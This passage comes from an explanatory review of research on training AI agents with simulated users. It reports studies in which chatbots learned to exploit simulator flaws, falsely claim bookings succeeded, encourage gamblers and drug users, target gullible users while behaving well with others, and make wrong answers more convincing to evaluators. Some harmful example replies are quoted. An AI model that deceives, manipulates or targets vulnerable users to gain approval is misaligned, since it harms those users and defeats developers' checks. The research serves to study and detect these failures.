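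Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. The researchers examined 45 failures of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of those with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people. People more often misunderstood the task or completed only part of it. An agent trained with simulated customers therefore gets less practice at helping someone who is confused.

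### What simulation can still compare

Zhou and colleagues recommend simulators for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons between agents. They advise developers to repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people and to report whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

Comparisons between agents are safer than absolute success rates because a shared error cancels out. If an easy simulated customer adds 14 points to the success rates of two agents, the difference between them is still correct. But the error may differ between agents. An agent that is good at getting information from vague customers gains little when the simulator provides everything unprompted, so the simulation understates its advantage. An agent trained with the same simulator may have an unfair advantage because it can overfit to that simulator's behavior. *Lost in Simulation* and the study by Zhou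 and colleagues each tested only one agent with people, so neither shows how often a ranking would change.

Suh and colleagues had 283 people compare several assistants. They trained copies of one small model in the same way, except that one copy learned from a role-playing language model and another from a simulator trained on real users' messages. Participants preferred the first copy to the untrained model in 50.6% of comparisons, so the training made no detectable difference. They preferred the second copy to the untrained model in 58.1%, with a margin of error of 3.8 points.

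An automatic test on real users' requests ranked the assistants in the same order but overstated how much people would notice the improvement. In that test, the two trained copies beat the untrained model in 55.4% and 68.4% of comparisons.

The simulator trained on real messages did well in Suh and colleagues' study, but simulators of its type did poorly on τ-bench, where UserLM-8B scored 62.0, probably because the tasks differ. A τ-bench customer has to follow detailed instructions, which simulators of this kind tend to lose track of. Suh and colleagues studied open-ended chats, in which natural reactions matter more. In the automatic test, the advantage over the role-playing simulator was largest for creative writing and not significant for maths and coding. A larger underlying model produced a better assistant when used for the simulator trained on real messages, but not when used for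 the role-playing simulator.

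## How agents exploit a simulated person

An agent that trains with a simulated user earns reward for anything that makes that user respond favourably, whether or not a real person would respond the same way. Simulated customers tend to volunteer too much information and forgive too easily. The agent can therefore raise its score by serving people better or by exploiting the simulator's mistakes, and the training algorithm reinforces both in the same way.

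### Why training finds the simulator's errors

Let $J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$ be the average reward that a policy earns with simulated users, and $J_{\text{people}}(\pi)$ the average it would earn with real ones. By definition,

$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) = J_{\text{people}}(\pi) + \left[J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{people}}(\pi)\right]$$

The term in brackets is the simulator's error for that policy. Training raises the left-hand side by increasing whichever term on the right is easier to increase.

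Suppose a booking assistant can simply ask for the customer's new travel date, which leads to the right booking 60% of the time with both simulated and real customers. It can also open with a long, confident summary of everything it might need. The simulated customer responds by reciting its whole hidden goal, and the assistant succeeds 90% of the time. Real customers find the summary tiresome, and the assistant succeeds with only 40% of them. Training with the simulated customer moves the assistant towards the summary, which would lower its success rate with real customers by 20 points.

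Offline learning has a similar weakness, because it favours actions whose value the agent overestimates. An agent with a simulator can try such an action repeatedly without correcting the error, because the simulated customer makes the same mistake every time and the action appears to work.

Even a rare flaw is likely to turn up in training. If one opening message in 1,000 triggers it, a developer who reads 100 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. The main training run that Zeng and colleagues describe had 1,000 steps, each with 64 tasks and eight attempts per task, or about half a million conversations in total. Such an opening would appear in about 500 of them.

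*Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out that simulated users are often so cooperative that a companion chatbot can score well by asking many questions. A real person has to feel willing to talk before answering.

These tricks fail with real people, but others work on them too. If the assistant learns to wear customers down until they accept the $380 flight, both real customers and realistic simulated ones will give in. In that case the simulator is accurate, and the problem is that the reward counts a customer who has given up as satisfied.

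### Tricks that work only on the simulator

Zeng and colleagues ran an experiment on what they call user-simulator hacking. They trained two copies of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, using DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer. The only difference was the simulator's temperature, a setting that controls how random a language model's choice of words is. If the model gives candidate word $i$ a score of $z_i$, it picks that word with probability

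$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

When two candidate words differ in score by one point, the model picks the higher-scoring word 73% of the time at temperature $T = 1$ and 99.995% at $T = 0.1$. A simulated customer at the lower temperature therefore responds to the same message in almost the same way every time.

The agent trained with the predictable customer earned more reward in training and reached a high reward sooner. The researchers tested both agents on τ²-bench with a different model, GPT-4.1, as the customer. The first agent's retail score peaked around step 600 to 700 and then fell sharply. The agent trained at the higher temperature held steady or improved, and eventually overtook it. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, the first agent's score never dropped. Zeng and colleagues plot these scores without stating the values.

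The higher training reward is weak evidence of a trick, because a predictable customer is also easier to serve. The later fall is stronger evidence, because the agent's score held with one customer and dropped with another, so the extra training must have taught it something specific to DeepSeek-V3.2. Zeng and colleagues suggest that it learned phrasings that draw out extra hints, but it may instead have become worse at handling wordings it no longer encountered. Since GPT-4.1 is also a simulator, the experiment doesn't show how well either agent would serve people.

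The exact database check did not prevent this, because the agent still needs information from the simulated customer to change the records correctly. A customer that gives hints too freely makes the correct change easier to find.

The same concern applies to the paper's main result. The best agent scored 79.5% on τ²-bench, up from 40.7% before training. The researchers trained it with the higher temperature, but DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and testing. Some of the gain might therefore disappear with a different customer, even though the benchmark's tasks were new to the agent.

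Researchers had found the same pattern before large language models were used to simulate customers. Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, built six simulated customers for a restaurant service and trained one system with each. Three simulators chose the customer's next action using hand-written rules, and three learned to choose it from recorded conversations. To produce sentences, each simulator used templates, retrieved real users' sentences, or generated new ones. Every system received +1 for success, −1 for failure, and −0.1 for each additional turn.

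The researchers then ran 200 conversations between each system and each of the six simulators, and had 100 online workers try each system. In the last column, a problem that a worker called partly solved counts as half.

| Simulator used in training | Success with that simulator | Average success with the other five | Problems solved, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, templates | 97.5% | 78.9% | 81.4% |
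| Rules, real users' sentences | 90.0% | 94.3% | 90.6% |
| Rules, generated sentences | 95.0% | 86.8% | 90.4% |
| Learned, templates | 99.0% | 54.1% | 78.1% |
| Learned, real users' sentences | 93.5% | 50.0% | 82.3% |
| Learned, generated sentences | 77.0% | 39.9% | 60.7% |

The system that scored highest on its own simulator, at 99%, came second to last with people. The system that did best with people had the second-lowest score on its own simulator. Performance on the other five simulators better predicted results with people, correctly identifying the two best systems and the worst one. However, the comparison covers only six systems, and the human scores have margins of error of five to seven points.

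Poor transfer can result from a gap in training as well as from exploitation. Shi and colleagues traced the weak results of the learned simulators to behaviour that the simulators left out. The rule-based customers sometimes asked whether there was anything else on offer, as real customers do. The learned ones asked less often, so a system trained with them had little practice with that question.

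Testing across simulators still works with language models. Suh and colleagues found that assistants trained with role-playing simulators did much worse when tested with a simulator trained on real users' messages. The assistant trained with that simulator also did well with role-playing customers not used in its training. This agrees with their study of human participants, who noticed no benefit from training with a role-playing simulator. Phan and colleagues trained agents in eight environments, with either GPT-5.5 or their own simulator, MIMESIS, as the user. When tested with nine other simulators, the agents trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine. If several of the nine simulators share a fault, such as excessive politeness, the results provide less evidence than nine independent tests would.

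### Training with a copy of oneself

An agent can also train with a copy of itself in the other person's place. This works well in competitive games such as Go. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why it can fail when the two players are on the same side. In the paper's competitive example, the agent assumes a perfect opponent and expects 3 points, but gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In its cooperative example, the agent assumes a perfect partner and goes for an outcome worth 8, but both players get 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

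They tested this on a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and serve it, which earns both of them 20 points. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. They split the recordings in half and trained one model on each half to imitate human players. They used one model as a training partner for an agent and the other as a stand-in for people in the tests.

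Agents trained with copies of themselves scored very well together but much worse with the test model. The agent trained with the imitation model scored better with the test model than they did. Sixty people also played all five kitchens, each person with one type of agent. The agent trained with the imitation model scored significantly higher overall than both kinds trained with other agents ($p = 0.01$ and $p < 0.01$). It was clearly ahead in three kitchens and about level with the better of those two kinds in the other two kitchens.

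In one kitchen, agents trained with copies of themselves used only the top pot and stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they moved as if everyone would walk in one direction and kept bumping into people who didn't.

Carroll and colleagues suspect that the difference was smaller with people than in simulation because people adapt. A player who noticed that the agent always took the same route could step out of its way, which the imitation model could not do. So a simulator can also make an agent look worse than it would be with people.

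The imitation model also made mistakes, and Carroll and colleagues warned that reinforcement learning would exploit them in situations missing from the model's data. In the same study, a planning program that chose its moves using one imitation model got stuck in loops when it played with the other. Carroll and colleagues also considered another explanation for their main result. The imitation model behaves more randomly than a trained agent, so training with it may have helped the partner cope with variety in general. They thought this unlikely because training with a varied population of agents had not solved the problem.

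Later work examined which kind of variety helps. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) added tomatoes to the game. An agent trained with a varied population of partners ignored a person who wanted to cook only tomato soup, and spoiled the soups by adding onions. Its training partners had apparently not varied in what they liked. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes agents trained with partners that follow different conventions for dividing the work. In the ring-shaped kitchen, only one of the four agents tested with 25 people scored higher than expert human partners did, and the difference was barely statistically significant ($p = 0.045$), so the evidence is promising but modest. The researchers attribute the agent's score to its having learned several conventions that people use and a way to recover when a partner departs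 from them.

### Tricks that also work on people

A better model of people made the agent a better partner in these experiments, but it can equally make the agent better at steering people. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) recorded how people behave in a simple task and trained a small neural network to predict each person's next choice. They then froze the network and used it as a simulated person to train a reinforcement learning agent. The agent earned reward when the simulated person did what the researchers had specified. Finally, they tested the trained agent on new people.

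The researchers used a model because training directly on people would have taken too long and needed too many samples. For two of the tasks, the model also followed the real person's choices during the final test and gave the agent a running summary of what that person had experienced.

In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiley face when they earned a cent. Before each choice, the agent decided which squares carried a reward. Its goal was to make people prefer a particular square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, so neither was better. In the second task, people had to press a key when they saw one shape and not press it when they saw a rarer one. The agent could change only the order of the shapes, and it received no information about the individual.

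The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person, the investor, received 20 units and could send some to a trustee. The amount tripled on the way, and the trustee chose how much to return. If the investor sent 10 units, the trustee received 30, and returning 10 left both with 20. The researchers trained two trustees on the same model of human investors. One earned reward for its own income, and the other for keeping the two players' total incomes equal.

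| Task | People behind the model | New people | Result with new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | They chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with 50% if they had no preference |
| Key presses | 770 | 139 | They made 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the order was random |
| Trust game, agent maximises its income | 232 | 209 | The agent earned more than a trustee that repaid at random |
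| Trust game, agent equalises incomes | 232 | 155 | The difference in income was smaller than with a random trustee |

All four effects were statistically significant ($p < 0.001$). With the squares, most of the simulated effect carried over to people. The model chose the target 76.4% of the time, which is 26.4 points above an even split, compared with 20 points above for people. The agent caused few extra errors in the second task, but it could control very little there. The researchers excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors, so the result applies to fairly attentive people.

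How well an agent's strategy carries over to real people depends on how closely the simulated person matches them. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an agent to steer simulated learners that use Q-learning. It led those learners to the target 73.4% of the time, but only 58.1% of the time when tested against the model of human choice. The agent trained on the human model reached only 55.2% against the Q-learners. Each agent had learned the weaknesses of the model it trained on, and the model of human choice resembled people.

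The tasks also made transfer to real people easier, because each step was a simple choice, such as which square to pick or how much to invest, and the model had learned from hundreds of people in similar situations. Dezfouli and colleagues caution that an agent can push a model into situations for which it has no human data, where its predictions may be poor. A chatbot can reach such situations much more easily because it can write any sentence.

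Both trustees in the trust game faced the same simulated investors, and only their rewards differed. The trustee that maximised its income repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply later and returned nothing in the last round. The other trustee encouraged people to invest more and shared the proceeds. A realistic simulator can therefore help train an agent that exploits people or one that cooperates with them, depending on the reward.

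People differ in how far an agent can steer them, which averages don't show. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, examined the choice and key-press tasks with a smaller model that is easier to interpret. How people tended to choose beforehand predicted how far an agent could steer them, with a correlation of −0.60, and 36% of people resisted.

### Teams with a misleading assistant

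In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) had 25 teams of three students answer 25 rounds of trivia questions with an AI assistant. In each round, the members discussed their answers and divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whom they trusted. The team earned the points it had given to those who answered correctly.

For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. For the last 15, without the students' knowledge, it chose between right and wrong answers to harm the team, planning ahead with a model of how the team's trust would change. For twelve teams, this was a cognitive model from psychological research that predicted trust from counts of right and wrong answers. For thirteen others, it was a neural network trained on data from human teams.

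Scores were significantly lower with the neural network assistant than in the rounds without an attack ($p < 0.01$) or with the cognitive model assistant ($p < 0.05$). The drop from the rounds without an attack to those with the cognitive model assistant was not significant ($p = 0.12$). The neural network also predicted the teams' trust more accurately, which fits the pattern in Dezfouli and colleagues' experiment.

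However, besides having different models, the two assistants used different reward formulas, and one planned to the end of the game while the other planned only five rounds ahead. The experiment also had no group with an assistant that gave wrong answers at random, so some of the loss may have come from the assistant's lower accuracy rather than the timing of its mistakes. Students did learn to distrust the assistant, but Musaffar and colleagues conclude that this happened too late to avoid the damage. Trivia also gives immediate feedback, unlike many real decisions.

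These results complicate the case for realistic simulators. A more accurate simulated person is vulnerable to fewer tricks that fail on real people, but the tricks that do work on it are more likely to work on real people too. Dezfouli, Musaffar and their colleagues deliberately built agents to steer or mislead. A chatbot rewarded for simulated approval isn't built for that purpose, but it is still rewarded for steering people whenever that raises approval.

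### What a high simulated score reflects

Simulated customers are easier for most agents, so a developer learns more from the gain during training than from the final score. Suppose an agent succeeds with 74% of simulated customers and 60% of real ones before training. If training raises these rates to 90% and 61%, nearly all of the gain is specific to the simulator. If it raises them to 90% and 76%, the whole gain has carried over to real customers, even though the agent's success rate is still 14 points higher with simulated ones.

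Changing the simulator is the easiest test. A sharp drop in performance shows that the agent depends on the simulator it trained with. If performance holds, that proves less, because simulators built from similar language models share many faults. The test is more informative if the developer repeats it during training, since the agent that Zeng and colleagues trained with a predictable customer still looked healthy at step 600.

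The developer can remove a suspected trick to find out whether a drop comes from the trick or from a gap in training. In the invented booking example, the developer would delete the confident summary from the assistant's messages. If success with simulated customers falls from 90% to 60% while success with real ones rises, the summary was exploiting the simulator. If the assistant instead fails whenever customers ask something the simulator never asked, the cause is a gap in training.

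A test with people needs far fewer conversations than training does, and a few hundred per version can reveal an improvement as large as NJFun's. But if people also give high reward, the agent may be serving them well or may have learned a trick that works on them. The developer then needs a measure of people's interests that is separate from the reward:

| Change in reward from people | Change in the separate measure | Likely explanation for the higher simulated score |
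|---|---|---|
| Little or none | Little or none | A trick that works only on the simulator, or a gap in training |
| Rises | Rises | The agent serves people better |
| Rises | Stays the same or falls | A trick that also works on people |

Because Dezfouli and colleagues had given both squares the same number of rewards, they could tell that the agent had created the preference for one of them. An outsider who saw only the choices might have concluded that people liked that square. In the trust game, the investor's income provides a separate measure.

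A week after booking, the developer could show the booking assistant's customers all the available fares and ask whether they would choose the same flight again. If the assistant has talked them into the $380 ticket, its influence may still affect their answer. A stronger test would randomly assign some customers to book without the assistant and compare the two groups' prices, stopovers and later cancellations.

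## How agents learn to deceive and manipulate users for reward

When an agent is rewarded for people's approval, it can get more reward by misleading them than by helping them, especially if they can't see everything it does or are easily swayed.

### Why a false claim can pay

Suppose the booking assistant tries to book the customer's flight and its software tool returns an error. If the assistant reports the failure, she presses thumbs-up 20% of the time. If it says the flight is booked, she does so 90% of the time, unless she finds out first. Let $d$ be the chance that she discovers the truth before rating the conversation, and suppose she never presses thumbs-up in that case. The false claim earns more on average whenever

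$$0.9\,(1-d) > 0.2$$

This holds for any $d$ below about 78%. The customer will discover the truth at the airport, after the assistant has received its reward. A check of the final database, as in τ-bench, would not reward the false claim, because the database contains no booking.

Careful customers are as easy to fool as careless ones when they can't see the error message. Other tricks depend on the user. A user is gameable if an agent can get positive feedback from them by harmful means. For example, a user who wants permission to gamble may reward an assistant for giving it, but one who wants to stop may not.

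### Training a chatbot on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training finds such strategies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open chat model that had already had safety training, and repeated the following steps:

1. The current chatbot talks to simulated users. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written about 128,000 opening situations, and no situation came up twice in a training run.
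2. A language model takes the user's point of view and rates each reply from 1 to 10. If it gives the rating $k$ a probability of $p(k)$, the reward is the average $\sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,p(k)$.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. The rest are not used.
4. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a training method, makes replies from the first group more likely and replies from the second less likely. It doesn't need two answers to the same request, which suits thumbs data.

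The researchers ranked conversations because the models did poorly when asked directly to give thumbs ratings only occasionally. With ranking, a sixteenth of the conversations always count as good, so training can pick up even a slight preference for misleading replies.

| Setting | Situation | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user is drawn to a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | Support for the habit | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
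| Booking assistance | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Not mentioning the error | To claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Action advice | The user is unsure whether to do something harmful | The user does it, enjoys it and rates the later replies highly | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | The question reveals the user's views | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

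Llama-3-8B-Instruct played the users in every setting except action advice, where the researchers found it too unrealistic and used GPT-4o-mini.

Before training, the chatbot rarely did anything harmful, though some of its advice about what to do was harmful and it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In one conversation, a couple wanted a table at a rooftop restaurant. The reservation system was down, and the error message included an instruction not to give false information, but the chatbot said it had booked the table. In another, it reassured a transplant patient that skipping one dose of an anti-rejection drug was unlikely to matter much.

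In a follow-up version of therapy talk, all of the chatbot's replies to gameable users on the worst topics became harmful. The measured rate was lower for milder topics such as overspending, partly because the model that judged harm often rated encouragement as harmless unless it was told that the user was gullible. The researchers estimate that this capped the measured rate across all topics at about 85%.

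Harmful behaviour also increased in three Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. It sometimes spread between tasks. A chatbot trained only on action advice consistently lied about bookings when the researchers moved it to that task. Episodes in the main experiments had only one or two turns. Carroll and colleagues' theory of changing preferences suggests longer horizons can make influence more rewarding, but training over up to ten steps was too unstable to test this.

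Williams and colleagues also asked one trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying, which its training had never included. The reasoning occasionally described exploiting a user's weakness, but far more often it justified the harmful advice as good for the user. A developer who searched the reasoning for open plans to manipulate people would therefore miss most cases. Written reasoning also doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

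### Targeting a small minority

Probably not everyone who seeks help with an addiction will reward a chatbot for encouraging it, so Williams and colleagues split the therapy users into "gameable" users, who rewarded harmful replies, and users who did not. Each user came with a short profile, like the notes a chatbot might keep from earlier conversations. The profiles described gameable users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

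Even when only 2% of users could be manipulated for reward, the chatbot learned to behave harmfully with them and normally with everyone else. The researchers illustrated this with two versions of a chef called Mateo, one independent and one gullible, who sent the same message about shouting at his staff and his wife. The chatbot praised the independent Mateo for facing the problem and offered to explore its causes. It told the gullible Mateo that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

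A little algebra explains why such a small group is enough. Let $q$ be the share of gameable users, $g$ the reward gained by misleading one of them, and $c$ the reward lost by trying the same thing on someone else. A chatbot that treats everyone alike gains by misleading people only if

$$q\,g > (1-q)\,c$$

At $q = 0.02$, the gain would have to be more than 49 times the loss. But a chatbot that can tell the groups apart can mislead only the gameable users. This raises its reward by $q\,g$ with no loss from the other users, so it benefits however small $q$ is. *On targeted manipulation and deception when optimizing LLMs*, a summary of the work, argues that the number of gameable examples probably matters more than their share. For example, a language model can learn about Paris even if less than 5% of its training data is about Paris.

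The result is also hard to see in an average. If the chatbot misbehaves with 90% of gameable users and never with anyone else, the share of harmful conversations is

$$0.02 \times 0.9 = 0.018$$

or 1.8%. A developer who reads 100 random conversations has a 16% chance of seeing no harmful ones and will typically see one or two, which might look like isolated mistakes. Among a million conversations there would be 18,000. Average satisfaction would rise slightly, because the gameable users are happier with the replies.

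However, the chatbot needs a reliable cue to target such a small group, and a profile that calls someone gullible is an unusually good one. Williams and colleagues also tried weaker cues. In one version, the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to target the gameable users even faster than before. In another, both groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart by their next message. In that version, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

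In these follow-up tests, half of the users were gameable. Suppose a cue appears with 75% of gameable users and 20% of others. If half of users are gameable, 79% of those with the cue are gameable. If only 2% of users are gameable, that share falls to 7%, and misleading everyone with the cue increases expected reward only if $g$ is more than 13 times $c$. The experiments therefore show agents targeting a rare group with a clear cue and a large group with a weak one, but not a rare group with a weak cue. A real chatbot with months of notes on a user might have much better cues than a single message provides.

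### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm. They first mixed examples of safe behaviour from two public datasets into every round of training. This helped little, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data.

The second was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried a general instruction to look for harm, a list of written principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. In a fourth version, they used the rejected conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best.

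In the booking setting, filtering changed the form of the deception. One user wanted a pass for a film festival but worried that reading subtitles would be tiring. When the tool failed, the original chatbot mentioned a technical problem, and the chatbot trained without a filter invented dates and a $50 price. The one trained with a filter didn't mention the error, agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film before buying a ticket. This reply contains no false statement, but it turns the user's doubt into a reason not to book. The filter often let such replies through, even though it had access to the failed tool call and its instructions classified hiding an error as deception.

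In therapy talk and political questions, the filter removed most of the harmful examples, but the chatbot still became harmful. The researchers suggest it extrapolated from the examples that remained. Suppose the filter allows a reply that sympathises with a gambler and one that calls a small bet understandable, but rejects one that recommends betting. If users rate the second reply above the first, training pushes the chatbot towards indulging the gambler, and discarding the third reply gives it no penalty for going further. Cursor's Composer exploited a similar gap when the company discarded its broken tool calls instead of penalising them. If this explanation is right, removing every harmful example is not enough, because users' ratings of the harmless ones can still train the chatbot towards harm.

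### Standard tests

In the conference version of the paper, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) checked whether three public tests, on which higher scores are worse, would detect the trained chatbots. The first two measure sycophancy. One measures how much a model's quiz answers change when the user suggests an answer, and the other measures how much its feedback on a piece of work changes when the user gives an opinion of it or claims to have written it. The third measures how often the model completes sentences in a toxic way.

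| Chatbot | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Action advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

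The chatbot that lied about bookings scored exactly the same on the tests as before training, and the one that targeted 2% of therapy users scored slightly better. Safety data made the scores more misleading, because it greatly improved them while leaving the chatbot's behaviour in therapy conversations about as harmful. The tests contain no failed bookings and no profiles of gullible users, so they don't include the situations in which these chatbots had learned to misbehave.

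### Whether the simulated users are realistic

The users in this training were all simulated, and they approved of harmful replies largely because of how the researchers had written their instructions. Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the settings are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and harmful choices that reliably lead to better ratings.

They reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does. They argue that a small minority of real users giving this kind of feedback is enough, and they expect such feedback because people like to hear that they are right, rate a reply before its consequences appear, and can't see everything a chatbot does. They add that some users may reward harmful behaviour deliberately.

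The reply is most convincing for bookings, where anyone could make the mistake. For therapy talk, its strength depends on how many gameable people give ratings and how easily a chatbot can recognise them. Suppose 2% of users are gameable and, like the programmers who used Cider Chat, they rate 0.6% of the chatbot's responses. A million responses would produce about 120 ratings from gameable users. A large service could collect enough of these ratings to learn from within days, but a small one might never do so.

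A test with real people would be expensive and, in a setting such as drug addiction, unethical. The researchers note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. These cases are too few to show that the training was the cause.

### A shopping assistant that stops reporting what it knows

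A model might also make false claims because training left it less able to identify the facts. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) tested this by comparing Llama-3-8B before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. The model acted as an assistant in a simulated online shop, where a shopper asked for a product with a certain feature but could see only the prices. The researchers looked at what the assistant said about the cheapest product, which would please the shopper most if it had the feature.

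| What the assistant's data shows | Says the product has the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |

They also estimated what the model "believed" from the probabilities it gave to different answers on a multiple-choice question about the product. These estimates still largely matched whether the product had the feature, but the model's statements to shoppers now depended on this much less. Better product data would therefore not fix the problem. The shopper was satisfied before she could use the product, like the user who gave a thumbs-up for a flight that doesn't exist.

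### Wrong answers that convince real evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested trained models on real people. It distinguishes three rewards. $R^*$ is whether an answer is correct, $R^{\text{human}}$ is whether a person with limited time approves it, and $R^{\text{train}}$ is the automatic stand-in for human approval used in training. Training raises $R^{\text{train}}$, and the experiment measured how it affected the other two.

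In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose one of two answers to a question about a long text and argued for it. The researchers trained one version with a reward model based on general chat preferences and another with a reward model built for this task. In the programming task, a model of the same size earned reward if its program passed the two easiest tests, which imitated how people check code.

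Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students with programming experience then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten minutes for each program, and they were paid more for correct judgements. The last column shows how often they approved wrong answers.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgements | Wrong answers approved |
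|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers hardly became more correct. With the task-specific reward model, the readers did worse than chance. Laziness doesn't explain this, because the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

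The trained models had learned to make errors harder to find. In the reading task, they invented more believable evidence and stopped contradicting themselves. Their incorrect programs became harder to read but passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote. One such program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The same evaluator had rejected the untrained model's program, which passed 58.3% of the full set.

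### A dispute about the reading experiment

Wen and colleagues presented this as a result of ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They found that the training code had cut the texts from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500, and that 86–88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what was left. The reward models never saw any of the text. The policy therefore usually couldn't know the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise one, so training could do little except make arguments sound more convincing.

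Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with the full texts, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and written reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of correctness. When they went back to the shortened texts and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall. The full texts therefore explain the large gain, but the newer model or the written reasoning may account for some of the difference from the original result.

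In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, Wen and colleagues reply that many developers shorten texts to save computing power. They also say they withheld the text from the task-specific reward model on purpose, because real raters don't have time to read long documents.

The second point has some merit, because a text of that length takes about a quarter of an hour to read at normal speed and the evaluators had three minutes. But even a hurried rater reads some of the text, and the reward model was given none of it. The critique is also limited because it covers one of the three training set-ups and includes no repeat of the tests with people. About a third of the programming tasks were also cut short, but Chandna and colleagues doubt that this explains most of the effect on those tasks.

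The evaluators did approve more wrong answers, but which kind of training causes this is still in question. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the one in its title, namely that training makes wrong answers more convincing when the reward can't distinguish right from wrong. Feedback from a customer who can't see a failed tool call has the same flaw. The dispute also weakens part of Williams and colleagues' reply about realism, because they cited this study as evidence from real people. Carroll worked on both their paper and the critique, and the critique accepts that training on users' feedback creates an incentive to mislead users.

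### Competing for an audience

Businesses and politicians might train models to win customers or votes instead of thumbs-up. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news articles. A model wrote two versions of each item, and GPT-4o-mini, playing an audience of 20 different people, chose between them. The model then learned to imitate the version the majority preferred. In a second method, it also learned to predict the audience's comments.

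Under the second method, the trained models beat their untrained versions in 50.5% to 57.5% of comparisons on new items, where 50% would mean no improvement. GPT-4o then checked their messages for several kinds of harmful content:

| Share of messages with | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
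| Populism in campaign statements | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models were told to be truthful. The exception was Llama's rate of disinformation in posts, which fell by more than a quarter while its posts became more popular. The paper's summary gives relative changes, which sound more dramatic than the absolute ones. Its "188.6% more disinformation" is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts.

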